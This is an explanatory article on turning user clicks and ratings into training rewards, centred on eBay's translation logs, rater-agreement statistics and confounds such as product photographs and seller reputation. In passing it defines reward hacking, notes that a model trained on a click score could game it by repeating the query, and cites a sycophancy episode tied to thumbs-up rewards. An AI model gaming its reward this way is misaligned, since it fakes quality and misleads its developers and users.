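# Using clicks and ratings from users as training rewards: confounds, adversarial raters and what the signal misses

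## How clicks and ratings become training rewards

Many products show people machine-generated text, such as a translated product title, a chat assistant's answer or a suggested line of code. The companies that run these products record how people respond, and some use the records to train the next version of the system. A *user signal* is any record of what a user did or said about an output, used as evidence of the output's quality. The developer converts signals into a *reward*, the number the system is trained to increase.

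The standard way to get rewards for a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators judge outputs and the model trains on their judgements. Clicks and ratings are cheaper because a busy website can collect them in bulk without paying anyone. Another reason to use them, given by Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, is that annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while everyday users may care about other things. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether a star or a click measures quality.

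### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a signal users give to judge the output, while *implicit feedback* comes from what they do for some other purpose.

| Signal | The act behind it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | The user picks a grade, usually from one to five | Explicit |
| Thumbs | The user presses a button to approve or disapprove | Explicit |
| Emoji reaction | The user selects a message and attaches a heart or similar | Explicit |
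| Click | The user opens a result to see what is behind it | Implicit |
| Reading time | The user stays on an answer to take it in | Implicit |
| Copy | The user takes the text to use it elsewhere | Implicit |
| Rephrased request | The user asks again in other words, hoping for a better answer | Implicit |

Users rarely give explicit ratings. Joachims observed this about web search in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), and Han and colleagues at Meta found that about 0.1% of assistant messages receive a heart. Behaviour is much more plentiful, and almost any record of it can serve as feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers reading chatbot answers and tracked their gaze through their webcams. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025)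 used a scheme from earlier work to sort users' follow-up messages into praise, no feedback and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points it out and corrects it, or asks for something the answer left out.

Papers differ in what they call implicit feedback. Han and colleagues include the heart reaction, although the user has to hold a finger on the message and choose the heart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, group likes with copies, and Liu and colleagues include a typed "Great job!" Under the definitions above, hearts, likes and typed praise are all explicit, because the user meant to pass judgement. The distinction matters because people who know they are grading can grade carelessly, or falsely on purpose, while somebody who copies a paragraph usually just wants the paragraph.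 It therefore helps to check what the users did in a study of "implicit feedback".

### The training loop

Whatever the signal, the procedure is much the same:

1. The current system produces an output, and the product shows it to a user.
2. The product logs what the user does.
3. The developer computes a reward from the log.
4. Training adjusts the model so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so.
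5. The updated model goes live and users see its outputs, which produce the next batch of signals.

Step 2 records feedback only on the output the user saw. If a shopper gives a translation two stars, the log doesn't include ratings for the other translations the system could have produced, or show which words were wrong. This is called *bandit feedback*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he chose. Ordinary supervised training is easier because a human translation supplies the right answer.

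A model can learn *online*, updating as feedback arrives, or *offline*, from a stored log. Companies tend to prefer offline learning because they can test the new model before customers use it. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, worked offline at the shopping site eBay for this reason. But the logged feedback is about the *logging system*, the earlier system whose outputs users saw, and the model in training produces different outputs. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, treats this as a counterfactual question about what feedback the new model would have received in the old one's place. The more the two differ, the harder the question is to answer. Commercial translation systems make it harder still because they show only the translation they score highest, so they get no feedback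 on the alternatives.

One remedy is to collect feedback, retrain the model and release the new version quickly. Cursor, a code editor company, trains its Tab model on the suggestions that programmers accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar arrangement for the company's coding assistant. Cursor tracks signals such as whether the assistant's edits stay in the project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through a set of tests. At that pace, the signals come from people using the model being trained, or one almost identical to it.

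Another remedy is a *reward model*, a model that developers train to predict the reward of an output nobody has rated. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation and the assistant's reply. They labelled a reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted replies in the data to 10%. The model estimates the probability that a user would give a new reply a heart, and it can score as many candidate replies as training requires. Its scores also reflect whatever led users to give hearts, good or bad.

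Developers usually combine user signals with other training rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behavior.

Two more terms belong to step 4. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A *shuffled-feedback control* tests whether the rewards caused a model's improvement after training on a log, since the model may have improved just from training on a lot of new text of the right kind. The developer retrains the model with the rewards randomly reassigned among the outputs and checks whether training with the real rewards gives better results.

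### From search clicks to chat assistants

The practice began with search engines. For each query, Joachims stored the query text, the ranking the user saw and the links the user clicked. Links on his results page went through an intermediate server that recorded the click and then forwarded the user to the page, so collecting the data took no effort from the user. He then trained a ranking function on the clicks. *Query Chains*, by Radlinski and Joachims, extended the idea to users who search several times for the same thing, and drew training data from how they reworded their queries, an early version of the signal in chat logs when users rephrase a request.

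Online advertising made clicks a routine training signal. An advertising system estimates the probability that a given visitor will click a given advertisement. Showing the advertisement with the highest estimate earns the most today, but the system can only learn the click rate of a new advertisement by showing it. Translation systems that learn from user feedback later faced the same tradeoff.

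Translation researchers studied bandit feedback with simulated users. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University ran that year. Each entrant started with a German-to-English system trained mostly on news and had to adapt it to product descriptions. A server sent a German sentence, the entrant returned one translation, and the server replied with only a numerical score, never a correct translation. The server then sent the next sentence, up to a total of 1,297,974.

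The number was a version of BLEU, an automatic score of a translation's overlap with a human reference, where higher is better. BLEU takes the proportion of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, *p*₁, and the same proportion for sequences of two, three and four words, *p*₂ to *p*₄. It then combines them:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The factor *B* is below 1 when the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that were likely to be correct. The score runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. A short sentence may share no four-word sequence with its reference, which would make the product zero, so the organisers replaced zero counts with a small value.

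Overlap stands in for two qualities that translators distinguish. *Adequacy* is how completely and correctly a translation conveys the source text, and *fluency* is how well it reads in the target language. A shopper is better off with a jumbled product title that has every detail correct than with one that reads like native Spanish but gives the wrong voltage. The rating instructions that Kreutzer and colleagues gave their expert annotators also put adequacy first. A title with all its information intact earned at least four stars whatever its grammar, and fluency decided only whether it got the fifth.

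The simulated users of 2017 gave noisy grades because Amazon's editors had written many of the reference translations to please customers. The editors expanded abbreviations and dropped irrelevant details, so a faithful literal translation could score badly. The simulation was otherwise ideal, since it graded every translation and its grades were not affected by photographs or dishonesty. Sokolov and colleagues speculated that, with real users, copying a translation could count in its favour and correcting it could count against it.

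Kreutzer and colleagues moved to feedback from real customers the following year. They trained a recurrent neural network, a design that large language models have since displaced, but their questions about the evidence also apply to chat assistants, where the stakes are now larger. OpenAI reported, for instance, that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward.

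### The two eBay logs

eBay is a useful running example because one company collected an explicit and an implicit signal on the same kind of output, English product titles that its system had translated into Spanish.

The explicit signal came from product pages, where visitors who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and an invitation to rate the translation out of five stars. eBay stored the original, the translation and the rating. The log that Kreutzer and colleagues received covers 69,412 titles and about 148,000 ratings. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and for these the researchers used the average.

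Visitors got no guidance on what three or four stars should mean, and they saw the stars only if they moved the mouse over a title. The pop-up let a bilingual visitor check the translation against the source, but a visitor who knew no English could judge little beyond fluency. The ratings were available only in aggregate, as Kreutzer notes, so nobody could trace a run of odd ratings to a single person. eBay has since switched the feature off.

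The implicit signal came from search. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, retrieved matching English products, and translated their titles into Spanish. When the shopper clicked a title, eBay stored the original query, its translation, and the English and Spanish versions of the title. It kept no record of titles the shopper saw but didn't click. Kreutzer and colleagues don't mention storing the clicked title's position in the list.

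A click could follow a bad query translation or a bad search, so the researchers filtered the collection. They dropped a record if the query was identical in both languages or if more than 90% of the words in the translated query were missing from the English title. This left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

Clicks determine which titles enter the log, and the reward for each title is the share of the query's words that appear in the Spanish title. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The title contained "bicicleta" but translated "lock" as "cerradura", a word more often used for door locks, so it scored 0.5. The score is based on the assumption that shoppers will probably be happier with titles that use their own words. That is sensible, but a system trained on this score alone could easily game it by repeating the query as the title.

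### What a signal depends on

Neither log measures translation quality directly. A signal depends on the output's quality, but also on what else is on the page, whether the user saw the output, and what the user was trying to do.

The most obvious problem is that ratings can reflect the rest of the page. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that eBay's star ratings reflected the product photograph, the product itself or the customer's satisfaction with the purchase. Some influences of this sort are only noise. A shopper in a bad mood gives a low rating to whatever title she sees, but with enough ratings these moods average out. A more serious problem is a *confound*, which is a cause of the signal, other than output quality, that varies with the output shown. Each eBay title appears beside its own photograph, so a dull picture lowers the same title's rating for every visitor, and collecting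 more ratings would not remove the effect.

Clicks also depend on which items users see. Joachims pointed out that practically nobody will click the link at rank 10,000, even if it is the best match for the query. Satisfied users also differ in whether they leave a signal. Wang and colleagues give the example of people who copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. *Propensity* can mean either the probability that a user sees an item or the probability that a satisfied user leaves a signal.

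Finally, raters may have aims other than judging the output. A *careless rater* gives feedback without paying attention to the output, perhaps tapping five stars to close the rating box. An *adversarial rater* deliberately gives false feedback to change the system. For example, a seller might mark down a rival's translated titles.

Judging a signal therefore involves two properties. *Reliability* is how closely repeated judgements of the same output agree, and *validity* is how well the signal measures what the developer thinks it measures. A signal can be reliable without being valid. If every shopper graded the photograph, their star ratings might agree closely and still carry no information about the translation.

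## Compare user ratings with expert judgements

The first check on any user rating is to have qualified people grade a sample of the same outputs and compare their grades with the users'. For translation, a qualified judge must at least be fluent in both languages. Experts make mistakes too, so the developer should measure how well they agree with one another before using their grades to assess the users' ratings.

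### Drawing the sample and measuring agreement

User ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Kreutzer and colleagues report that half of the eBay titles have five stars, but the counts in their appendix (40,064 of 69,412) give 58%. With a random sample, the experts would spend most of their time on five-star titles and see few low-rated ones. It is better to sample the same number of titles from each rating level. To estimate percentages for the whole log, the developer then has to weight each level by its share of the log.

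The experts also need written instructions that define each grade. At eBay, one star meant an insulting word or an error bad enough to mislead a shopper about the product. Two stars meant that important information was missing or wrong, and three stars meant that only less important information was missing or wrong. Several experts should grade each item independently, without seeing the users' grades. It also helps to show each expert some items twice, to check whether they give the same grade both times.

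*Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement among several judges who sort items into categories. For each item, take every pair of judges and find the proportion of pairs that chose the same category. The average over all items is the observed agreement, *P*. Judges would sometimes match by luck, and the expected amount of luck, *P*ₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of each category. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck, as a fraction of the most there could be:

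κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If judges use five grades equally often, the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If pairs of judges give the same grade 30% of the time, kappa is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.125.

*Spearman's rho* compares two sets of grades for the same items, here the users' and the experts'. Rank the titles by each group's average grade and let *d* be the difference between a title's two ranks. With *n* titles and no ties:

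ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Rho runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose users rank five titles 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and experts rank them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Star ratings produce many ties. When titles tie, they share their average rank, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Ranks suit star ratings because nobody knows whether the step from three to four stars means as much to a shopper as the step from four to five.

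### The eBay audit

Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual annotators re-rate a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. The experts barely agreed with one another (κ = 0.12), and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (ρ = −0.05).

The researchers then gave three other annotators the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings, shown with its title and translation. A majority of the annotators agreed with 42.3% of the ratings, and agreement between annotators was moderate (κ = 0.45). They mostly accepted the high ratings and rejected the low ones.

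The 42.3% applies to this sample, which was also balanced, and not to eBay's ratings as a whole. If balanced means equal numbers at each star level, an annotator who thought every translation was good would agree with 40% of the ratings, all of them fours and fives. The same annotator would agree with a much larger share of the full log, where most titles have five stars. The exercise does suggest that the low ratings are the suspicious ones.

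Kreutzer and colleagues print two product titles as examples. For a car phone charger with a voltage tester, users gave the Spanish translation 4.56 stars on average, the experts gave it 4.33, and the other annotators accepted the users' rating. For the bean seed title "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP", users gave the translation one star, the experts gave it 4.66, and the other annotators rejected the users' rating.

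The experts seem to have been lenient about both the beans and the charger, and the one-star shopper may have been partly right. The bean translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English, so a shopper who knows only Spanish can't tell that the product is beans. It also moves "King" from the purple variety to the green one. Under the written instructions, that looks like two stars or perhaps three. The charger's translation, as printed, omits "Universal 4in1 Dual USB", which should have kept it below four stars.

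The examples also show a weakness of kappa. Three whole-number grades can average 4.66 only if they are 5, 5 and 4. Most people would call that near-agreement, but only one of the three pairs matches exactly, and kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. A kappa of 0.12 on star ratings therefore probably understates how closely these experts agreed.

### Predicting the stars from the text

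Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict a title's stars from its English and Spanish text. On 6,942 held-out titles, its predictions correlated with the real stars at *r* = 0.12. (This is Pearson's *r*, which has the same range as rho but uses the values themselves instead of their ranks.) They trained another model of the same basic design on a simulated reward, the BLEU score of each translation against a human reference, and its predictions reached *r* = 0.88.

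They attribute the difference to the variance and skew of the star ratings. Training minimised the squared error, which favours predictions near the mean, a poor strategy when more than half of the ratings are at the maximum. Another possible reason is that the model was given only the text. If shoppers were responding to the photograph, their ratings would look random from the text alone, however consistent they were.

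Being predictable does not make the simulated reward a better measure of quality. BLEU is a fixed formula applied to words, so moods and misclicks don't affect it. A model could predict the length of a title even more accurately, but length does not measure quality. Automatic scores can also mislead developers who rely on them. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that one system came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, while human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. A low *r* suggests that training on the signal will be difficult, but developers still need the expert sample when *r* is high.

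### What a near-zero correlation can prove

Unreliable grades produce low correlations whatever people are rating, so ρ = −0.05 does not by itself show that eBay's users were rating something other than the translation.

Treat each grade as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of a set of grades is then the share of its variance that comes from the true scores. If the users' errors are independent of the experts', the correlation between their grades is

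observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of users × reliability of experts)

The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the square root is a ceiling. If both reliabilities are 0.3, the observed correlation can be at most √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.3, even if users and experts have exactly the same idea of a good translation. (The formula is exact for Pearson's *r* and a reasonable guide for rho.)

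Averaging ratings from more judges raises the ceiling because the average is more reliable than a single rating. If one judge has reliability *r*, the average of *k* judges has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If we take the experts' kappa of 0.12 as a rough stand-in for the reliability of one expert, the average of three experts has a reliability of about 0.29, and the average of ten about 0.58. Kreutzer and colleagues don't report how well users agreed with one another, and about two thirds of the titles had only one rating.

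So a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 might have been the highest this audit could have found. The actual correlation is too low for that limit alone to explain, since with 1,000 titles, sampling error gives a range of roughly −0.11 to 0.01. If users were grading the translation, their ratings must have been almost entirely noise to produce a correlation that low.

The users' ratings may have been unreliable. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), attributes the failure to learn from the star ratings to their unreliability, because the same training methods had worked with simulated rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives the same explanation. But success with simulated rewards only rules out the training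 methods as the cause. If shoppers had consistently graded the photograph or the product instead of the translation, their ratings would also have been useless for improving translations and would also have shown a correlation near zero with the experts' judgements.

The reward model predicted the star ratings from the text, though only weakly (0.12), which is slight evidence that the ratings are not pure noise. But the English title names the product, so the model may just have learned which kinds of product get low ratings.

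The near-zero correlation is good evidence that eBay's star ratings were a poor measure of translation quality as these experts judged it. The correlation alone can't show that users rated something else.

### Five-point grades and pairwise choices

Asking people which of two outputs is better, instead of asking them to grade one alone, might produce more reliable judgements. People often find comparing easier, and the reward models behind chat assistants commonly learn from such choices. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested whether comparisons help with translation.

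The researchers took 400 German passages from TED talks and translated each into English with two systems, choosing passages where the two versions had similar lengths but differed in quality. Sixteen university students graded the 800 translations from one to five. Fourteen others saw the translations in pairs and picked the better one or said they had no preference. All were fluent in both languages. A quarter of the material appeared twice so that the researchers could measure each student's consistency.

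They used *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It suits star ratings better than kappa because it can take the size of a disagreement into account, so ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

| Measure | Five-point grades | Pairwise choices |
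|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |

The two kinds of judgement were about equal. The students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when they compared translations than when they graded them, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. But researchers can correct grades for harsh and generous raters, by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's standard deviation, which they can't do for choices between two translations.

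Dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement considerably, especially for grades, but it also discarded half of the graders. Dropping the most disputed translations instead, while keeping at least 70% of all translations, raised agreement to 0.32 for grades and 0.35 for choices. The students' comments suggest why some items were hard to rate. Graders struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other and to score a long sentence with one essential mistake. Students choosing between two translations struggled when both were similar or similarly bad.

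Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and compared its scores with an automatic error rate. Higher scores should go with lower error rates, and the correlation in that direction was 0.22 for the model trained on grades and 0.13 for the model trained on choices. Training translation systems with these reward models raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 with grades and to 27.8 with choices. Keeping only the consistent graders had greatly improved agreement, but it did not raise the BLEU score.

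Training on about a thousand items graded by students, with an alpha under 0.3, taught a system something, while training on 148,000 eBay ratings did not. I would find this difference in scale more informative than the comparison between formats if the two datasets were more similar.

 Low agreement among raters is survivable when their errors are random and they are at least trying to judge the translation.

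### What recent work recommends

Translation researchers have since moved away from asking only for a grade. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper version in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and then grade the translation from 0 to 100.

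Agreement is still modest even among professionals. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had three professional translators judge every item in three formats, using pairs of systems of similar quality. Alpha was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German when the translators marked errors in one translation at a time. When they only chose the better of two translations, it was 0.24 for both language pairs, similar to the students' agreement in 2018. When they marked errors in two translations side by side, it was 0.25 and 0.36. Comparison seems to help most when translators also have to point to the errors. It also makes them fairer. When two systems made the same mistake in Chinese to English, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68%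 if they saw them together.

Clearer instructions help too. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) added a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. In a larger trial, they varied the number of translations shown at once. Three worked best. The gap was 17.0 points, compared with 20.0 when annotators saw one at a time, and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference, chose this side-by-side format for its human evaluation.

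The choice of judges may matter more than the format. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation, whose annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and marked 0.65 errors. The paper's own annotators, using the same format under stricter language requirements, spent two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. Professional translators using a new format spent over six minutes and marked 4.66. Half a minute is not enough to find subtle errors, but the separate effects of skill, time and format are uncertain, because no group used both formats and more marks could partly reflect stricter judges.

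Popov and colleagues also recommend separate scores for accuracy (what translators call adequacy) and fluency. Among the eight sets of translations they compared, the human one ranked first for fluency but only third for accuracy, a difference that a single score would hide. Separate scores also let a developer auditing user ratings check whether users' stars follow accuracy or fluency.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review finished annotations of translation errors. Even when reviewing their own work, the translators marked 30% to 41% more errors, and agreement between separate groups of annotators rose. The researchers also planted false errors to test whether reviewers would trust the existing annotations. Reviewers left 13% of the false errors in place for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one reviewer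 left 79%. The eBay annotators who accepted or rejected ratings could see the user's stars, so some may have deferred to them in the same way; asking experts to grade from scratch avoids this problem.

Large evaluations can't always get several judges for each item. According to *In the Blind* (2026), only 19.2% of the translated passages in WMT's 2026 human evaluation received more than one annotation. In an audit of only a few hundred product titles, a larger share can have several judges.

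### Reading the results

The audit should report agreement among the experts, agreement among the users, and the correlation between the two groups, because the correlation means little without the other two figures.

| Experts agree? | Users agree? | Correlation between users and experts | Likely explanation and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | The ratings track quality as the experts define it. |
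| Yes | Yes | Near zero | Users are consistently rating something else, such as the photograph. Find out what before training. |
| Yes | No | Low, but close to the ceiling | Users are judging the translation, with a lot of noise. Collect more ratings per title and average them. |
| Yes | No | Far below the ceiling | The ratings are mostly noise, or different users are rating different things. Don't train on them yet. |
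| No | Either | Low | The experts are too unreliable to test the users. Improve the instructions or add judges, then repeat the audit. |

eBay's audit belongs in the last row if its kappa is taken at face value. Recomputing the experts' agreement with alpha would show how much of the problem came from counting near-misses as complete disagreements. eBay could also have compared titles with one rating against titles with many. The charger's average of 4.5625 stars, for example, requires at least sixteen ratings. If the correlation with the experts rose as the number of ratings grew, noise was hiding a real judgement of the translation. If it stayed near zero while users agreed with one another, they were grading something else.

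## Separate translation quality from the image, the product and the sale

eBay's shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the sale instead of the translation. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out these three confounds. All three can also influence clicks, though in different ways.

| Cause | Route to a star rating | Route to a click |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | It is on the same page as the rating box. A visitor who likes it may feel generous, and it can make a clumsy title understandable. | It appears in the search results and catches the eye before the shopper reads anything. |
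| Product | A visitor who finds the item shoddy or overpriced marks down everything on the page. | Shoppers open listings for things they want at a price they would pay. |
| Sale | A customer whose last parcel came late gives the next rating box one star. | The shopper hasn't bought this item yet, but may know the seller's reputation. |

The measurements below come from clicks on products, product reviews and seller ratings, so applying them to stars for a translation takes some inference.

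### The photograph

The evidence on clicks comes from *When relevance is not Enough* (Di, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2014), a study from eBay's research lab. It covers 29,000 searches containing the words "black dress", with 429,000 images from the first page of results. Limiting the study to one type of garment kept the products similar. An image classifier, about 82% accurate, sorted the photographs by whether the dress was on a person, on a mannequin or lying flat.

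Dresses worn by a person made up 24.65% of the listings displayed and 27.53% of the listings shoppers clicked, so they got about 16% more clicks per listing than dresses lying flat.

Shoppers' preference for photographs with human models held within each group of sellers and across price ranges. The comparison within groups matters because top sellers used human models more than casual sellers did (27% of listings against 18%), so shoppers might have been clicking because of the seller's reputation. Di and colleagues then showed crowd workers nine photographs at a time, without prices or sellers, and asked which two items they would be most likely to buy. The workers also favoured dresses shown on people.

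Even the survey doesn't settle this, because the photographs were of different dresses. If sellers hire models for their nicer dresses, a preference for the dress will look like a preference for the photograph. Telling the two apart would require photographs of the same dress with and without a model.

A photograph can also change how good a translation seems. For *Using Images to Improve Machine-Translating E-Commerce Product Listings* (2017), Calixto, Stein and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how hard English eBay listings were to understand, and 15 people to rate German ones. Half of them saw the product's photograph. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), the German listings averaged 2.83 without the photograph and 2.00 with it. The English average barely changed, from 2.50 to 2.40.

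Fifteen people is a small sample, but the German result is statistically significant and plausible. A shopper who can see a bicycle lock will work out what "cerradura" means. Photographs probably help poor translations more than good ones, which would narrow the gap between their ratings. But they wouldn't help a shopper notice a wrong voltage, which isn't visible in a picture.

Translated titles still matter when a listing has a photograph. eBay says it translates titles because an image alone doesn't give buyers enough information to decide which listings to open.

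### The product

Price affects how people rate things, though the direction is not entirely clear. ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds* describes six studies that Ying Zeng and co-authors published in November 2025. In each, one group rated products they had used, such as power banks and home theatre projectors, and another group read the ratings as potential buyers. The raters judged expensive products more harshly, and the readers did not allow for this.

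*Navigating by the Stars* is hard to reconcile with these findings. It compared Amazon ratings for 1,280 products with their prices and with quality scores from the magazine Consumer Reports. Consumers believed that ratings reflect quality minus price, but the data did not support this. The earlier studies found that readers ignore price when they should allow for it, while here they allowed for it wrongly. A developer who wanted to correct eBay's stars for price could not safely assume even the direction of the correction.

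Price also affects choices. After crowd workers picked their favourite dresses, Di and colleagues asked whether they would switch to one they had liked less. Only 193 of 536 would switch for a famous brand name, but workers were more willing to switch for a lower price. A better-worded title won't make up for a price that is clearly too high.

A product effect is most harmful when it correlates with translation quality, which is plausible on eBay. Calixto and colleagues note that many listings come from non-business sellers, who often aren't native speakers of the language they write in. Their titles are likely to be messier and harder to translate. Di and colleagues found that casual sellers also use fewer human models in their photographs. Poor translations and dull photographs would then tend to appear on the same listings, so a click log would exaggerate how much good translation helps.

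### The sale

Sellers' reputations affect buyers even when the goods are the same. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which an established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his own identity and some under new identities that he also ran. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price. The experiment measured payments, but a reputation that persuades people to pay more probably also persuades some of them to click.

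People are also reluctant to give bad ratings after a sale. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. The share of freelancers receiving five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years, so either the work had improved or the raters had lowered their standards.

To find out which, the researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from the written comments that came with them. They trained it on feedback from a short early period and then applied it to later comments. If employers had only become happier, their comments would have become warmer and the predicted stars would have risen as fast as the real ones, but the predictions rose much less. Filippas and colleagues estimate that lower standards caused more than half of the increase. As a simpler check, they looked at common sentences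 that employers had used in both an early and a late period, and found that the same sentences came with more stars in the later one.

The platform also asked employers for a private rating. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. Some employers said they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to hurt the freelancer's prospects. After ten months the platform began publishing the private ratings in batches, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which. These ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed.

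A two-star rating for a machine translation doesn't hurt anybody, so this pressure should be much weaker on eBay's translation ratings. It could still affect them if shoppers thought they were rating the seller. Filippas and colleagues cite a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that the median eBay seller had 100% positive feedback, and even the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. Misdirected ratings would therefore be mostly high, with an occasional very low one from an angry customer.

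The more practical worry is that shoppers' standards drift over time. Suppose a developer compares last year's star ratings for the old translation system with this year's for the new one. If shoppers have become more generous, the new system will look better than it is. A fair comparison needs ratings of both systems from the same period.

### Why more ratings do not help

A shopper's rating of a title can be written as

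rating = overall average + translation effect + product effect + noise

where the product effect covers everything that stays with the listing, including its photograph, price and seller. The noise differs from shopper to shopper, so averaging reduces it. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, the noise in an average of 16 ratings is 1.2/√16 = 0.3 stars, and with 1,600 ratings it is 0.03.

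The other two effects don't shrink. With enough ratings the developer learns their sum precisely, but eBay's log has only one translation of each title, so the two never vary separately. A three-star average could come from an excellent translation and a dreary product, or from a poor translation and an appealing product.

Collecting more *titles* helps if product effects are unrelated to translation quality. Attractive photographs will then accompany good and poor translations about equally often, and the product effects will average out across titles like any other noise. The casual sellers with their messy titles are a reason to doubt that the two are unrelated. Either way, the individual rewards would be misleading, because training would push the model hardest towards the translations that happened to accompany the most attractive products.

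Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of past rewards from each new reward in some of their training methods. This removes the reward level common to all titles, but the title of an attractive product still gets an above-average reward. A reward model doesn't solve the problem either, since it can learn which products get more stars and score their translations higher.

A small example with clicks shows how wrong the answer can be. Product A has a dull photograph and product B an attractive one. These are the true click rates with each translation:

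| | Poor translation | Good translation | Gain from the good translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A (dull photograph) | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| Product B (attractive photograph) | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 points |

Now suppose the log contains only A with its good translation and B with its poor one. The click rate is 2.0% for the good translation and 3.0% for the poor one, so a system trained on these clicks will learn to prefer the poor translation. The good translation adds 0.5 percentage points and B's photograph adds 1.5, but the log shows only the net difference, which favors the poor translation by 1.0 point.

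With 10,000 views of each product, the 95% confidence interval for the poor translation's apparent lead is about 0.6 to 1.4 points. With a million views, it narrows to 0.96 to 1.04, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the poor translation is better.

If the log had instead contained A with its poor translation and B with its good one, the good translation would have appeared to add 2.0 points, four times its real effect. Comparing the two translations within either product gives the correct effect, 0.5 points.

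### Random assignment

The most reliable way to get such a comparison is to prepare two translations of each title and show each visitor one of them at random. Everything else about the listing is then the same for both groups, including the photograph, the price, the seller and anything nobody recorded.

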